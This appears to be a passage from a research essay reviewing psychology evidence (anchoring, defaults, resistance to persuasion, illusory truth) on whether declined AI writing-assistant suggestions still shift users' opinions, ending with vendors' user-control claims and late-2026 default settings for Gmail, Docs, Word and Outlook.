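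This is the best evidence in the article that exposure alone can shift beliefs, because nobody accepted, declined or answered anything while the pictures were on screen. But the pictures may have seemed like information about who becomes a financial manager, which is a question of fact. By contrast, a writer who sees a sentence against the death penalty learns less about whether the penalty is wrong. The researchers also did not test whether any of these effects lasted beyond the experiment.

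### Suggested labels and figures

Studies of people who check an AI's work show how readily they accept suggestions, but show less about how the suggestions influence them afterwards. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label excerpts from community conversations. Half came from New York discussions of community resources and vaccine decisions during the pandemic, and half from Boston discussions before a mayoral election. A typical label for the New York excerpts was "Mistrust or Skepticism". Choosing labels takes interpretation, so the task is closer to forming an opinion than counting dots is. Five people read each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

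Without suggestions, people's labels for the New York excerpts had a 40% overlap with GPT-4's. When other people saw GPT-4's labels as suggestions, the overlap was between 81% and 87%, depending on how the suggestions appeared. In one version, the interface had already highlighted the suggestions, which adds a default effect. People working alone applied the label for basing vaccine decisions on data to four excerpts, while people who saw suggestions applied it to 19. Those with suggestions were no faster, and most groups felt more confident.

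The change could come from anchoring, people accepting labels to save effort, or GPT-4 drawing attention to something they had missed. Each person worked either with suggestions or without them, and nobody who had suggestions later labeled new excerpts alone. The study therefore measured only the text of the labels, just as counting one-sided sentences measures only the text of an essay. A high overlap also doesn't show what happened to the people who rejected a suggested label.

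In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 participants check carbon emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers made the first three of ten suggestions either all correct or all wrong, expecting this to affect how people treated the rest. The findings they emphasise are instead that people accepted more wrong figures when correcting them took extra work, and that people sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it. Bonuses for accuracy made no consistent difference.

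Even a clear effect of the first three suggestions would have shown only that people trusted later suggestions more or less. To show a lasting change in people's own judgment, the researchers would have had to remove the AI and let them read the reports themselves. The finding about sceptics is still relevant to people who accept no suggestions. Beck and colleagues measured attitudes to AI a week before the task, so the errors people found could not have affected the attitudes they reported. If sceptics are also more likely to decline every sentence from a writing assistant, many people who accept nothing may be unusually critical readers of suggestions.

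Psychologists have no good way to measure whether non-acceptors are less prone to anchoring. According to *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, most tasks that score individuals on how strongly anchors affect them have very low reliability, even though anchoring is easy to detect in a group's average.

### From estimates to opinions

Anchoring experiments usually ask about something people do not know. In one of Wilson and colleagues' experiments, the anchor did not affect students who felt knowledgeable about the United Nations, presumably because they could recall an answer instead of working one out. *50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier version of the meta-analysis, also lists knowledge as one factor that weakens the effect. If anchoring extends to opinions, it should mainly affect people who have to work out their answer, such as someone who has never thought about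 fracking, and not someone who can recall hers because she has supported the death penalty for twenty years.

A political attitude has no correct value, so people can't be unsure of it in the way they are unsure of a factual estimate. A student who guesses the number of African countries knows she may be far from the right answer. Someone who says the death penalty is wrong may be unsure what she thinks, but there is no correct answer for her to be far from. The answer format may also matter. In the studies by Röseler and colleagues, anchoring weakened or vanished when people marked a visual scale or chose between two options instead of typing a number. Attitude surveys usually offer a few fixed answers.

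Bhat and colleagues found in their interviews that writers often ask themselves whether they agree with an inline suggestion before rejecting it. In this respect, the suggestion resembles a classic anchor more than an incidental one, because the writer makes roughly the same kind of comparison as someone asked whether the true percentage is higher or lower than 65. A writer who keeps typing without considering the suggestion makes no such comparison, like the people who merely saw a number.

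Selective accessibility gives the clearest reason to expect a shift in someone who rejects the text. While deciding whether to use the sentence about courts making mistakes that no appeal can undo, the writer may remember a man who spent years in prison for a murder he did not commit. She rejects the sentence and defends the death penalty, but his case is still easy to recall when she takes the survey a few minutes later, and it makes her answer a little less firm. The broad version of biased scanning, in which the assistant's viewpoints stay accessible in memory, makes much the same prediction.

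Selective accessibility, the claim that a bare number makes people search their memories for facts that support it, has fared badly in recent tests. The metastudy's results fitted it less well than they fitted adjustment or explanations based on noise in people's judgments. But an assistant's sentence already contains a supporting reason, so the writer does not have to search for one. The sentence could therefore shift the writer's belief even if selective accessibility is wrong about numbers. It would then be simpler to call the shift persuasion by an argument than anchoring.

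Insufficient adjustment predicts a shift only if the writer starts from the assistant's position. This is plausible for an undecided writer who pauses after "The state should" and reads a complete opinion before forming her own. She finds "not take lives" too absolute, moves towards a position she can accept, and stops while still closer to abolition than she would have been on her own. A writer with a settled view would probably start from that view instead. Because the survey comes later, the explanation also requires that the undecided writer either repeats the position she reached while writing or remembers the suggestion and starts from it again.

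Scale distortion gives little reason to expect a shift. The theory concerns numbers on the same scale as the answer, and the sentence about the courts contains no number. Bahník cites experiments in which comparing an object with another object, instead of with a number, left estimates unchanged. If the sentence did change how strong a "leaning no" feels on a five-point scale, the writer would tick a different box while holding the same opinion, and researchers would count that as an attitude shift.

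Psychologists have also proposed that anchoring is a kind of attitude change. *The Effect of Depth of Processing and Delay on the Anchoring Effect* describes this view, in which people may take the anchor as a hint about the true value without thinking much, or may weigh it carefully, in which case selective accessibility applies. A writer could decline a suggested sentence because it is clumsy and still take it as a hint about what informed people believe, but if she declined it because she thought it false, she has already judged it a poor hint. The metastudy's results did not fit this view especially well either.

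People who notice an influence can also correct for it too much. Wilson and colleagues point out that this often happens in priming experiments, where a recently encountered idea affects a later judgment. Participants who realise where the idea came from tend to shift their judgments in the opposite direction. In the researchers' own anchoring experiments, however, participants corrected too little. Nobody has established whether an inline suggestion more closely resembles a prime or an anchor, so a writer who recognises that her assistant is biased could end up on either side of her original opinion.

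Anchoring would most directly affect the factual estimates that opinions partly depend on. Suppose an assistant suggests that 10% of prisoners on death row are innocent (an invented figure), and the writer finds this absurd and rejects the suggestion. She might later estimate 4%, when she would have said 2% without the suggestion. This would closely resemble the wheel-of-fortune result, though the assistant, unlike the wheel, might seem to know something. Whether her opinion of the death penalty also changed would depend on how much its risk to innocent people matters to her. Researchers could test this by randomly varying the suggested number and asking for the estimate and the opinion separately.

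## Default effects and the people who depart from the default

A default is the option that applies if a person does nothing, and the default effect is the tendency to end up with it. Organ donation is the classic case. In the early 2000s, Germans became potential donors only if they signed up, and 12% had done so. In neighbouring Austria, everyone counted as a donor unless they registered an objection, and 99.98% had not. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) note in *When and why defaults influence decisions* that teachers of the subject often show a chart of such figures, with rates in the high nineties where people must opt out.

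Austrians were probably not eight times as keen on organ donation as Germans. Austria's 99.98% consent rate includes everyone who never thought about it. Actual donation rates differed much less. Between 1991 and 2001, European countries that presumed consent had about 16.4 donors per million people, compared with 14.1 in the others, after adjusting for differences in religion, education and medical infrastructure. *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019), a review of the evidence, also treats presumed consent as one of many factors in how many organs people donate.

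Researchers also made the comparison in an online experiment, where 161 people could change their status with a mouse click. The share who agreed to donate was 42% when people started as non-donors, 82% when they started as donors, and 79% when they had to choose with no default. So about a fifth refused both when they started as donors and when there was no default. Perhaps most of the people who opted out would have said no anyway.

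### Why people stay with a default

Psychologists usually give three reasons why people keep a default. One is effort, since leaving a box alone is easier than working out whether to change it. Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later required a notarised statement, which takes much more effort.

People may also follow a default because they see it as an implied endorsement, assuming that whoever chose it thinks it is the best option for them. *Recommendations implicit in policy defaults* (2006) describes four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving in which people took the default as the recommended course of action. In an exploratory analysis, *The joint effect of framing and defaults on choice behavior* links people's willingness to follow a default to their beliefs about why someone had preselected it.

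The third reason is that people treat the default as a reference point and see any departure from it as a loss, and losses tend to weigh more heavily than gains of the same size. *Nudging to donate organs* gives the example of Bob, who values keeping his organs after death more if the law lets him keep them by default. He may therefore stay a non-donor in a country with that default and a donor in a country with the opposite default, even though his general views are the same.

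### How large the effect is

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. Each dataset compared people's choices when an option was preselected with their choices when they had to select it themselves. The average effect size was d = 0.68. For yes-or-no choices, preselecting an option raised the share of people who ended up with it by an average of 27 percentage points. The results varied widely. The effect was clearly positive in 46 datasets, indistinguishable from zero in ten, and negative in two.

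Two coders rated how strongly each study's design was likely to trigger each of the three causes. They rated endorsement from 0 to 2, and each point was associated with an increase of 0.32 in d, so studies with a clear endorsement had effects about 0.64 larger than otherwise similar studies with none. Designs that made the default a reference point had effects 0.31 larger. Effort made no detectable difference, but few of the experiments varied it as much as Chile did. The coders worked from descriptions of the studies because hardly any researchers had measured these causes directly.

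Defaults are one kind of nudge, a change in how someone presents a choice that leaves every option open, and researchers disagree about how well nudges work. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, combined 447 results and reported an average effect of d = 0.43, with moderate publication bias. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, judged the bias severe. Their correction, which averages over several models of how results get published, reduced the effect to 0.04. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other corrections on the same data and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate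 change*, reached a similar conclusion about attempts to change environmental behaviour without paying people.

Government trials also point to smaller effects. DellaVigna and Linos (2020), in *RCTs to Scale*, obtained the records of two American government "nudge units", including unpublished trials. Across 126 trials with over 23 million people, the average nudge raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points, against 8.7 points in a sample of journal articles. In the version published in 2022, they attribute about 70% of that gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples.

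Critics object to reducing such different interventions to one number. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, made this complaint about both the original average and the corrected one. In Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, Maier and colleagues agreed that the variation between studies was an important issue. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) adds that 91% of the published estimates are positive, so an average near zero depends on assuming that many negative results went unpublished. Under the critics' own models, the truly positive effects still average between 0.26 and 0.44. That range offers limited reassurance, because the positive half of any spread has a positive average. If true effects followed a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.3, the positive ones would average about 0.24, and a designer would still not know whether a particular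 nudge had a positive effect.

Defaults may be an exception to all this. DellaVigna and Linos left default changes out of their main analysis, saying that these tend to have larger effects, and Szaszi and colleagues count defaults among the few nudges they would expect to have large and consistent effects. But both papers cite the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, so they don't add independent evidence. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for publication bias and found that, if anything, studies with larger effects were missing, though they advise caution because the results varied so much. Maier and colleagues' closest figure is for "structure" nudges, which include defaults. The average effect for this group fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with plausible values from 0 to 0.43, and they call the evidence undecided. Defaults probably change what people end up with, but how much is less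 certain than it seems from the 27 points.

### What a default effect leaves out

A default effect is a difference in choices, so it mostly concerns the people who stay with the default. If 40% of employees join a pension plan when they have to sign up, and 67% are in it when the employer enrols everyone and lets them leave, the default effect is 27 points. It comes from employees who would not have signed up themselves but do not leave once enrolled. The other 33% are outside the plan under both rules, so the effect would be 27 points whether automatic enrolment improved their opinion of pensions, worsened it or left it unchanged.

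People who opt out of a default are also an unusual group. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, reports that whether a nudge works depends on whether the person already wanted the option. If so, people who opt out will include a large share of those who never wanted the default, and a survey of their opinions would have the same selection bias as a comparison of non-acceptors with a control group.

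Few researchers have measured what people think of a default after rejecting it. The closest evidence comes from two sets of experiments that recorded what people who rejected a default did next.

### People who erased or rejected the default

Fosgaard and Piovesan (2015), in *Nudge for (the Public) Good*, had 227 economics students in Copenhagen play a game in groups of four. Each student had 20 points and could put some of them into a common pot, which the researchers doubled and divided equally. A point in the pot was worth two points to the group but returned only half a point to the student who gave it. Each student filled in 21 boxes with the amounts they would give if the others gave an average of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 20.

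The boxes already contained zeros for 105 of the students and numbers matching what the others gave for another 76. The rest had empty boxes. Anyone could erase the numbers, and most did (96 of the students with zeros and 62 of those with matching numbers). Even so, answers averaged 7.9 in the zero group and 9.5 in the matching group, a gap too large to attribute to chance.

Those averages include the students who kept the default. But anyone who kept the zeros has an average answer of 0, and anyone who kept the matching numbers has an average of 10, so we can take them out:

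(7.9 × 105 − 9 × 0) / 96 = 8.6

(9.5 × 76 − 14 × 10) / 62 = 9.4

About half the original gap of 1.6 points remains among students who rejected the default. Selection bias may have made this remaining gap look smaller than it was. A selfish student who saw zeros could keep them and so be left out of the comparison, while an equally selfish student who saw matching numbers had to erase them and so was included. However, Fosgaard and Piovesan tested the difference only for all students together, so the smaller gap could be due to chance.

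The students then played ten rounds of the game with no default. Those who had seen matching numbers gave about 1.9 points more per round than those who had seen zeros, and the gap did not shrink. The defaults may have had a lasting influence, but a small difference at the start could also have sustained itself, because students learned after each round what the others in their group had given, and most people in such games give more when others do. Neither group differed significantly from the students who had started with empty boxes, so it is unclear whether the zeros discouraged giving, the matching numbers encouraged it, or both.

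Fosgaard and Piovesan suggest anchoring, which is a reasonable explanation because the erased numbers were on the same scale as the answers. The students may also have changed their expectations without changing their values. A student who found a zero in every box might have guessed that others would give little, and given less herself to avoid being exploited, while valuing cooperation as much as before.

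Donkers, Dellaert and colleagues (2020), in *Preference Dynamics in Sequential Consumer Choice with Defaults*, found that a default can push people who reject it further in the other direction. They asked people to choose a frame for an imaginary sofa and then a fabric. For some, the more expensive frame was preselected. Of the people who rejected it for the cheaper frame, 54.3% also chose the cheaper fabric, compared with 45.7% of those who chose the cheaper frame with nothing preselected. The researchers suggest that turning down a default takes more thought than making the same choice without one, so the preference behind it carries over more strongly to the next choice.

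The people in this comparison sorted themselves into the two groups by their own choices. The groups may still have been much alike, because the default hardly changed how many people chose the cheaper frame (28.1% with it and 26.5% without). In another experiment by the same researchers, on hotels and rental cars, people who rejected an expensive default hotel were no more likely to choose the cheaper car than people who turned that hotel down when there was no default. However, fewer than one in ten people rejected the default hotel, so that group was small.

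The students seem to have stayed closer to the numbers they erased, whereas the sofa buyers moved further from the price they had refused. Neither experiment measured attitudes, and neither gave an argument for its default.

### Endorsement of a rejected option

Of the three reasons people stay with a default, only implied endorsement gives much reason to expect that someone who turns down an option will still shift towards it. The effort of filling in a form may keep an employee in a pension plan, but it stops mattering once she has filled it in. Loss aversion might make her regret leaving, though she has just shown that she could bear the loss. However, an employee who leaves because she needs the money this year may still take automatic enrolment as a sign that people who understand pensions think she should save, and her opinion of saving could improve even though she has left the plan.

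Donkers and colleagues expect that a preselected option may act as a recommendation even to people who choose something else, and may pull their later preferences towards it. They add that rejecting a default can lead people to wonder about the motives of whoever set it. A customer who decides that a shop preselected an expensive frame to make money has no reason to take it as advice. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite an earlier finding that defaults work less well when people distrust whoever designed the choice.

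With a writing assistant, it is less obvious who would be endorsing the suggestion. A woman who types "The state should" and sees "not take lives" in grey might think that the company behind the software opposes the death penalty, or that most people who begin a sentence this way finish it like that. Either would be a kind of endorsement. She might also see the text as just a wrong guess at what she was about to say, which would not be an endorsement. Researchers could test whether these interpretations matter by showing everyone the same suggestions with the accept key disabled, and randomly varying what they tell people about where the suggestions come from.

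### AI paragraphs and inline suggestions

Some AI tools produce a whole draft, which is the default because it stands unless the user changes it. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) studied what people do with such drafts. They gave 1,501 adults in the UK three political propositions each. For each proposition, participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph, based on the rating, the reasons or the participant's own paragraph. The researchers asked participants to edit the AI's version until it reflected their opinion.

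Participants edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and most of the edits were minor. This looks like a strong default effect, but it could also mean that people liked what they read, since the AI had started from their own views. Their later choices support the second explanation. In 63% of cases, they said they would rather use the AI's version than their own to explain their opinion, although neither was preselected and they had already written their own. In about half of those cases, they said that the AI's paragraph reflected their opinion better. To separate satisfaction from the default effect, the researchers would have needed a group who saw the same paragraph but had to add it to an empty page themselves.

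Paragraphs that writers left alone could still misrepresent them. Readers who did not know which paragraphs came from an AI judged the writers' opinions to be 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale when they read the AI-assisted versions. Most writers had said they would not want this. In a follow-up with 669 new writers, Röttger and colleagues warned some about such distortions before they edited, but the warnings had no reliable effect on how often they made changes.

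Röttger and colleagues report writers' opinions of each proposition before they saw the AI's paragraph but not afterwards, so the results concern the text and not any change in belief. A second rating would have been especially useful in the 15.7% of cases in which writers clearly preferred their own paragraph, because they had read the AI's version, could have corrected it, and still turned it down. Even in those cases, the AI was usually arguing for the writer's own side, so any exposure effect would probably have made people more sure of their opinions instead of changing their minds.

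In a separate experiment, the researchers gave paragraphs from the main study to 7,996 readers, who rated their agreement with a proposition before and after reading. On a 100-point scale, the AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further towards the position argued than the human-written ones did. These readers had nothing to accept or edit, so the difference must come from reading alone. But unlike users who see a suggestion and don't accept it, they had not rejected the text and were not writing their own argument.

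An inline suggestion is a much weaker default than a prefilled paragraph. A prefilled paragraph is like automatic enrolment in a pension, because it stays in the document unless the writer removes it. An inline suggestion is more like a sign-up form that appears whenever she pauses, because the grey text enters the document only if she accepts it. Strictly speaking, the default in an inline editor is her own text, so the default effect should help to keep the suggestion out.

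The causes of default effects also apply differently to inline suggestions. A writer who keeps typing does not lose the suggestion, because it was never part of her document. Endorsement may still influence her, since the software has shown her one particular sentence. Effort can favour the suggestion, but only because pressing the tab key is easier than composing 24 words, and that would be true even if the sentence were not a default. People can therefore accept a lot of inline text without any default effect, as many did in the 2023 experiment on social media.

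Who declines a suggestion depends partly on how much effort declining takes. A writer has to delete a prefilled paragraph to reject it, and she has usually read enough of it to know she doesn't want it. She can decline an inline suggestion by continuing to type, so the people who accept none include some who never looked at them. People who reject a prefilled paragraph are therefore probably more determined, and findings about their opinions might not hold for people who type past grey text. The stronger default in an inline assistant is the setting that turns it on, which affects how many people see suggestions at all.

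## Whether resisting a message protects the original opinion

A writer who reads a suggestion, thinks it wrong and types something else has resisted a persuasive message. There is evidence that resisting can leave people surer of their own view, but also that claims people doubt, or know to be false, can still affect what they believe. Psychologists had long assumed that a resisted message left the person's opinion unchanged.

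### Growing more certain

In 2002 Zakary Tormala and Richard Petty published experiments in which students read arguments for making them pass extra exams to graduate. The researchers asked the students to list counterarguments. Everyone read the same arguments, but the researchers told some students that these were the strongest available and others that they were weak. A control group knew about the proposal but read an unrelated article.

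In one experiment, all three groups ended up with much the same attitude to the exams. But students who thought they had resisted strong arguments were more certain of their attitude, averaging 6.16 against 5.10 in the control group. With a standard deviation of about 1.87, that gives

d = (6.16 − 5.10) / 1.87 = 0.57.

Students who thought the arguments were weak averaged 4.33, which was not significantly different from the control group. Tormala and Petty's explanation is that people who notice they have resisted a strong case infer that their opinion must be right, but they infer little from resisting a weak one. In another experiment, students read new arguments for the exams about 15 minutes later. Those who thought they had already resisted a strong message did not change their attitudes significantly, but the others did.

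*Resistance strategies and attitude certainty in persuasion* (2023) reports a similar result with 241 students who favoured drug testing for people on welfare. They read three arguments against it, which the researchers described as either strong or weak, and wrote down their thoughts. A computer then told some of them that their thoughts refuted the message very well, regardless of what they had written. Among these students, certainty averaged 7.0 on a nine-point scale after "strong" arguments and 6.12 after "weak" ones (d = 0.53), though their attitudes did not differ significantly. The experiment had no group that read nothing, so the students may have grown surer after the "strong" arguments or less sure after the "weak" ones.

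The computer told the remaining students that their thoughts supported their own opinion, and for them the description of the arguments made no difference. Many writers who decline suggestions are probably more like these students. For example, a woman who skips a suggested point about wrongful convictions and types her own reasons for the death penalty is supporting her view without refuting anything.

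Resisting a message can also make people less certain of their opinion. When Tormala and Petty had a computer tell students that their counterarguments were poor, the students' attitudes stayed the same but their certainty fell. A writer who supports the death penalty might also become less certain if she rejects an AI suggestion saying it violates the Eighth Amendment but cannot think of a reply.

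More certainty does not always protect an opinion either. *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty* (2008) found that it strengthens one-sided attitudes but weakens those of people with mixed feelings. Writers who don't accept suggestions may also rarely become more certain. In follow-up experiments, resisting a message made people more certain mainly when they had thought hard about it, and only when it came from an expert. A writer who sees a suggestion as a bad guess at her next words has no reason to feel that her opinion has withstood a challenge.

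### Pressure and warnings

People sometimes resist a message because of reactance, which eCampusOntario's textbook chapter *ELM and Resisting Persuasion* describes as the strong emotional response people have when someone seems to be taking away their freedom to choose. They may ignore the persuader or do the opposite of what the persuader wants. An assistant that keeps suggesting arguments for one side could provoke reactance, and some of the people Bhat and colleagues interviewed did write against an assistant's suggestions. But a suggestion puts little pressure on the writer, because it disappears at the next keystroke.

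Research on forewarning shows more about how resistance works. *Forewarned and Forearmed* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) combined experiments that warned people they were about to receive a message against their own view. Positive values in this table mean that warned people were closer to the message's position than the comparison group was.

| When researchers measured attitudes | Comparison group | Studies | d |
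|---|---|---|---|
| After the warning, before the message | No warning | 20 | 0.37 |
| After the message | Message without a warning | 17 | −0.38 |
| After the message | Neither warning nor message | 7 | 0.21 |

The middle row shows that warnings helped people resist. The bottom row, which is closest to comparing non-acceptors with a control group, suggests that the message still had some effect on warned people. But results varied considerably across the seven studies. When Wood and Quinn allowed for that variation, the plausible values for the effect ranged from −0.15 to 0.61, so the message may have had no effect on warned people in general.

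The top row is surprising because people moved towards a message they had not yet heard. Wood and Quinn think that people who expect to lose an argument agree in advance to avoid feeling gullible. The shift was large when people expected the message to come from an expert (d = 0.71) and absent when they expected it to come from someone like themselves. It also disappeared when the researchers said the message had been cancelled, so it was probably not a real change of mind.

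Reactance does not seem to have been the main cause of resistance. If it were, warnings that someone intended to change people's minds should have worked best, but they produced about as much resistance (d = −0.45) as warnings that gave only the topic and the position (d = −0.42). Whether people argued back seems to have mattered more. In six experiments that varied how much the issue affected participants, warnings produced strong resistance when it affected them directly (d = −0.92) and none when it did not (d = −0.01). Two other experiments provide the review's clearest evidence that a message can push people away from its position. In these, people who listed their thoughts between the warning and the message ended up further from that position than people who received neither.

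### Claims that seem truer when repeated

In the illusory truth effect, people judge a statement to be truer because they have seen it before. *That's just like, your opinion, man* describes an early experiment in which Hasher and colleagues asked people to judge statements such as "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies". People judged more statements two and four weeks later, and rated those they had already seen, including false ones, as more valid than new ones. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to take in, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth.

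Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for small studies' tendency to report large effects, they estimated the average effect at 0.37 on a measure read like d. They also cite experiments in which the effect persisted even when people knew enough to recognise that a statement was false. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* reports that repetition increases belief in a claim even among people whose views it contradicts.

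The effect depended heavily on what people did when they first saw a statement. It was 0.47 if they had only read or heard the statement and 0.42 if they had done something unrelated, such as rating how interesting it was. If they had judged whether it was true, the effect was 0.10, indistinguishable from zero. So a writer who reads a suggestion while thinking about her own sentence may be more open to influence than one who stops to ask whether the suggestion is right. However, Ye and colleagues cite evidence that this protection wears off after about two days.

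In these experiments, the effect reversed when researchers signaled that a statement was false, for example through feedback or a warning that its source was unreliable. Repeated claims then seemed slightly less true than new ones (−0.18). A writer who thinks "that's wrong" about a suggestion might protect herself in the same way, but she has only her own judgment to rely on.

Most of this research concerns factual statements. For statements nobody can verify, the effect was 0.31, but that figure rests on only 12 results and covers meaningless sentences as well as opinions. People can also come to find a statement truer without changing their position on the issue. A woman may become more willing to believe that courts make mistakes and still think the death penalty is worth the risk.

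### Claims that people know to be wrong

False claims can also keep affecting people's reasoning after they are corrected, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* describes a well-known experiment by Johnson and Seifert in which people read a story about a warehouse fire. An early statement implied that someone had stored flammable materials carelessly, and a later one corrected this. People still drew on the false explanation when they answered questions about the fire, even if they remembered the correction. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness* notes that researchers usually compare such people with others who never read the false claim, and that a difference between the two groups often remains despite the correction.

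*Debunking*, a meta-analysis covering 6,878 participants, found that misinformation still had a large effect after a correction (d from 0.75 to 1.06). The effect persisted more when people had thought of reasons to support the misinformation, which fits the research on self-persuasion that Bhat and colleagues cite.

Psychologists disagree about how well corrections work. A meta-analysis of 75 studies put the average benefit of correcting false claims about science at d = 0.11, which could be due to chance. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) dispute that meta-analysis in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, concludes that corrections generally reduce false beliefs without eliminating them. Some corrections do better. In *Debriefing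 works*, people who had received a detailed explanation that certain news stories were fake found those stories less believable a week later than fake stories they had not seen.

*Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19* found that negative misinformation still affected people's attitudes after a correction, while positive misinformation did not. The corrections worked equally well on both, but the negative misinformation had affected attitudes more to begin with.

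The large effects in *Debunking* are a poor guide to how a declined suggestion might affect a writer. People in these experiments usually had no reason to doubt the false claim when they read it, and may have used it to make sense of the story before they read the correction. A writer who rejects a suggestion immediately never relied on it. Continued influence is more relevant to someone who finds a suggestion plausible, reads on, and only later decides it was wrong.

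### When people argue back

People are more likely to defend an opinion if they notice that someone is trying to change it. Few seem to notice this with inline suggestions, since most participants in the 2023 and 2026 experiments thought their assistant was reasonable and balanced. The unsuccessful warnings in 2026 and the experiments that warned people about anchors show that noticing is not always enough.

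People also need a reason to argue with a message. Wood and Quinn report that in most of the six experiments that varied how much an issue mattered, students in the high-stakes group heard about a university policy that would soon apply to them. Someone who writes about fracking for a small payment usually has less at stake. In the older experiments, warnings did nothing when the issue did not affect people directly, so lower stakes may be one reason the 2026 warnings failed.

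Arguing back also takes attention. In three experiments, an unrelated task between the warning and the message removed the resistance. A writer is in the middle of her own sentence when a suggestion appears, and she can dismiss it without answering it. She may still have objections already in mind, because her task is to argue for an opinion. But the control group argues for its opinions too, so only the additional arguments that suggestions provoke would make non-acceptors differ from it.

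Repetition could make suggestions more persuasive or less. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 27 times and found that the statements seemed truer the more often they appeared. An opinionated assistant may make much the same point several times as the writer pauses. The wording will vary, but Ye and colleagues found that restating the gist of a claim worked at least as well as repeating it exactly. But a writer who has seen five sentences in a row against the death penalty is more likely to realise that the assistant is biased.

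### Three predictions for non-acceptors

These findings support different predictions about people who see suggestions but accept none. Researchers could test these predictions by showing suggestions against the death penalty to a randomly chosen group whose accept key is disabled.

| Prediction | Reason to expect it | Supporting observation |
|---|---|---|
| Movement towards the assistant | Familiar claims seem truer, and few people notice an attempt to persuade them | The group ends up closer to abolition than the control group, and more so when each argument appears several times |
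| No movement | People dismiss suggestions as wrong guesses and forget them | The groups' averages are nearly identical at every starting opinion, although eye tracking shows that people read the suggestions |
| Movement away | People notice the bias and argue back | The group ends up further from abolition, and more so when the issue affects people directly |

I expect people who read suggestions without judging them to shift slightly towards the assistant's position, and people who care about the issue and argue back to keep their original opinion or move somewhat further from the assistant's.

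These shifts could cancel out in the average, and the spread of the answers would hardly reveal them. Suppose the suggestions move half the group up by 0.3 points and the other half down by 0.3, whatever their starting opinions. If the standard deviation was 1.25, it becomes

√(1.25² + 0.3²) = 1.29,

which is too small a change to detect with a few hundred people. Researchers would have to measure beforehand what people thought and how much the issue mattered to them, then look at each kind of person separately.

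Researchers would also need to separate a person's position from her certainty, which a single survey question can confuse. A woman who moves from a firm no to abolition (1) to leaning no (2) may have come to see some merit in it, or she may oppose it as much as ever but feel less sure that she is right. Researchers would count both as an attitude shift towards the assistant. If she answers 1 and then becomes even more certain, her answer cannot change, so the survey would miss a suggestion that had hardened her view. A separate question about how certain she is would distinguish these cases.

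## The safety claim that users can always decline

Makers of writing assistants tell users that they stay in control because they decide what to do with each suggestion. Grammarly, whose software checks and rewrites text inside other companies' programs, makes this claim most fully. Its *Our commitment to the responsible innovation and development of AI* promises users "the context to choose whether to accept or reject a suggestion" and adds that they can always turn off various AI features. Its *User Agency in AI Deployments* (2024) goes further, arguing that enabling people to make informed decisions about AI "ultimately makes AI use safe". In this argument, control means accepting or dismissing suggestions, and people can make informed decisions because the company explains what a suggestion is based on and is open about bias in its models.

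Microsoft makes a narrower promise about Copilot, its AI assistant. *Use Writing suggestions to review content in Word* tells users "You control what changes to make" and says Copilot will not overwrite their text. Blake Barnes, who runs the Gmail product, described Google's approach to Fortune magazine. In *Google’s guru of Gmail says there are 3 different types of AI*, Lichtenberg (2026) writes that users of suggested replies remain the "ultimate arbiter" of what Gmail sends. Barnes expects to loosen this control in steps. Gmail will first suggest actions for users to approve, and later some users may let it send certain kinds of email on its own.

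These statements are about what users put in a document or send in an email. Only Grammarly's 2024 article argues that user control makes the suggestions safe, and none of the companies discusses how reading a suggestion and declining it might affect someone's opinions.

### Default settings in late 2026

Google and Microsoft now start most of their users from opposite defaults.

| Product | Inline suggestions by default |
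|---|---|
| Gmail | On, except for organisations in some regions |
| Google Docs, Slides, Sheets and Drawings | On |
| New Outlook for Windows, Outlook on the web | Off since July 2025 |
| Word for Windows, the web, Android and iOS | Off from September 2026 |
| Classic Outlook for Windows, Outlook for Mac | Off from September 2026 |

Gmail's inline suggestions, which Google calls Smart Compose, work only if a broader setting for "smart features" is on. According to Google's guide for administrators, this setting is off by default for organisations based in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Japan, Switzerland and the UK, and on by default everywhere else. Administrators can change the default, and users can override it. The same setting also controls the sorting of mail into categories and the summary cards for trips and parcels, so an employee in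 Paris who turns it on to have promotions filed separately may start seeing suggested sentences too. She can turn off only the suggestions, because Smart Compose has its own switch, which applies on every device where she uses the account. Smart Compose is on by default in Docs and Google's other office programs.

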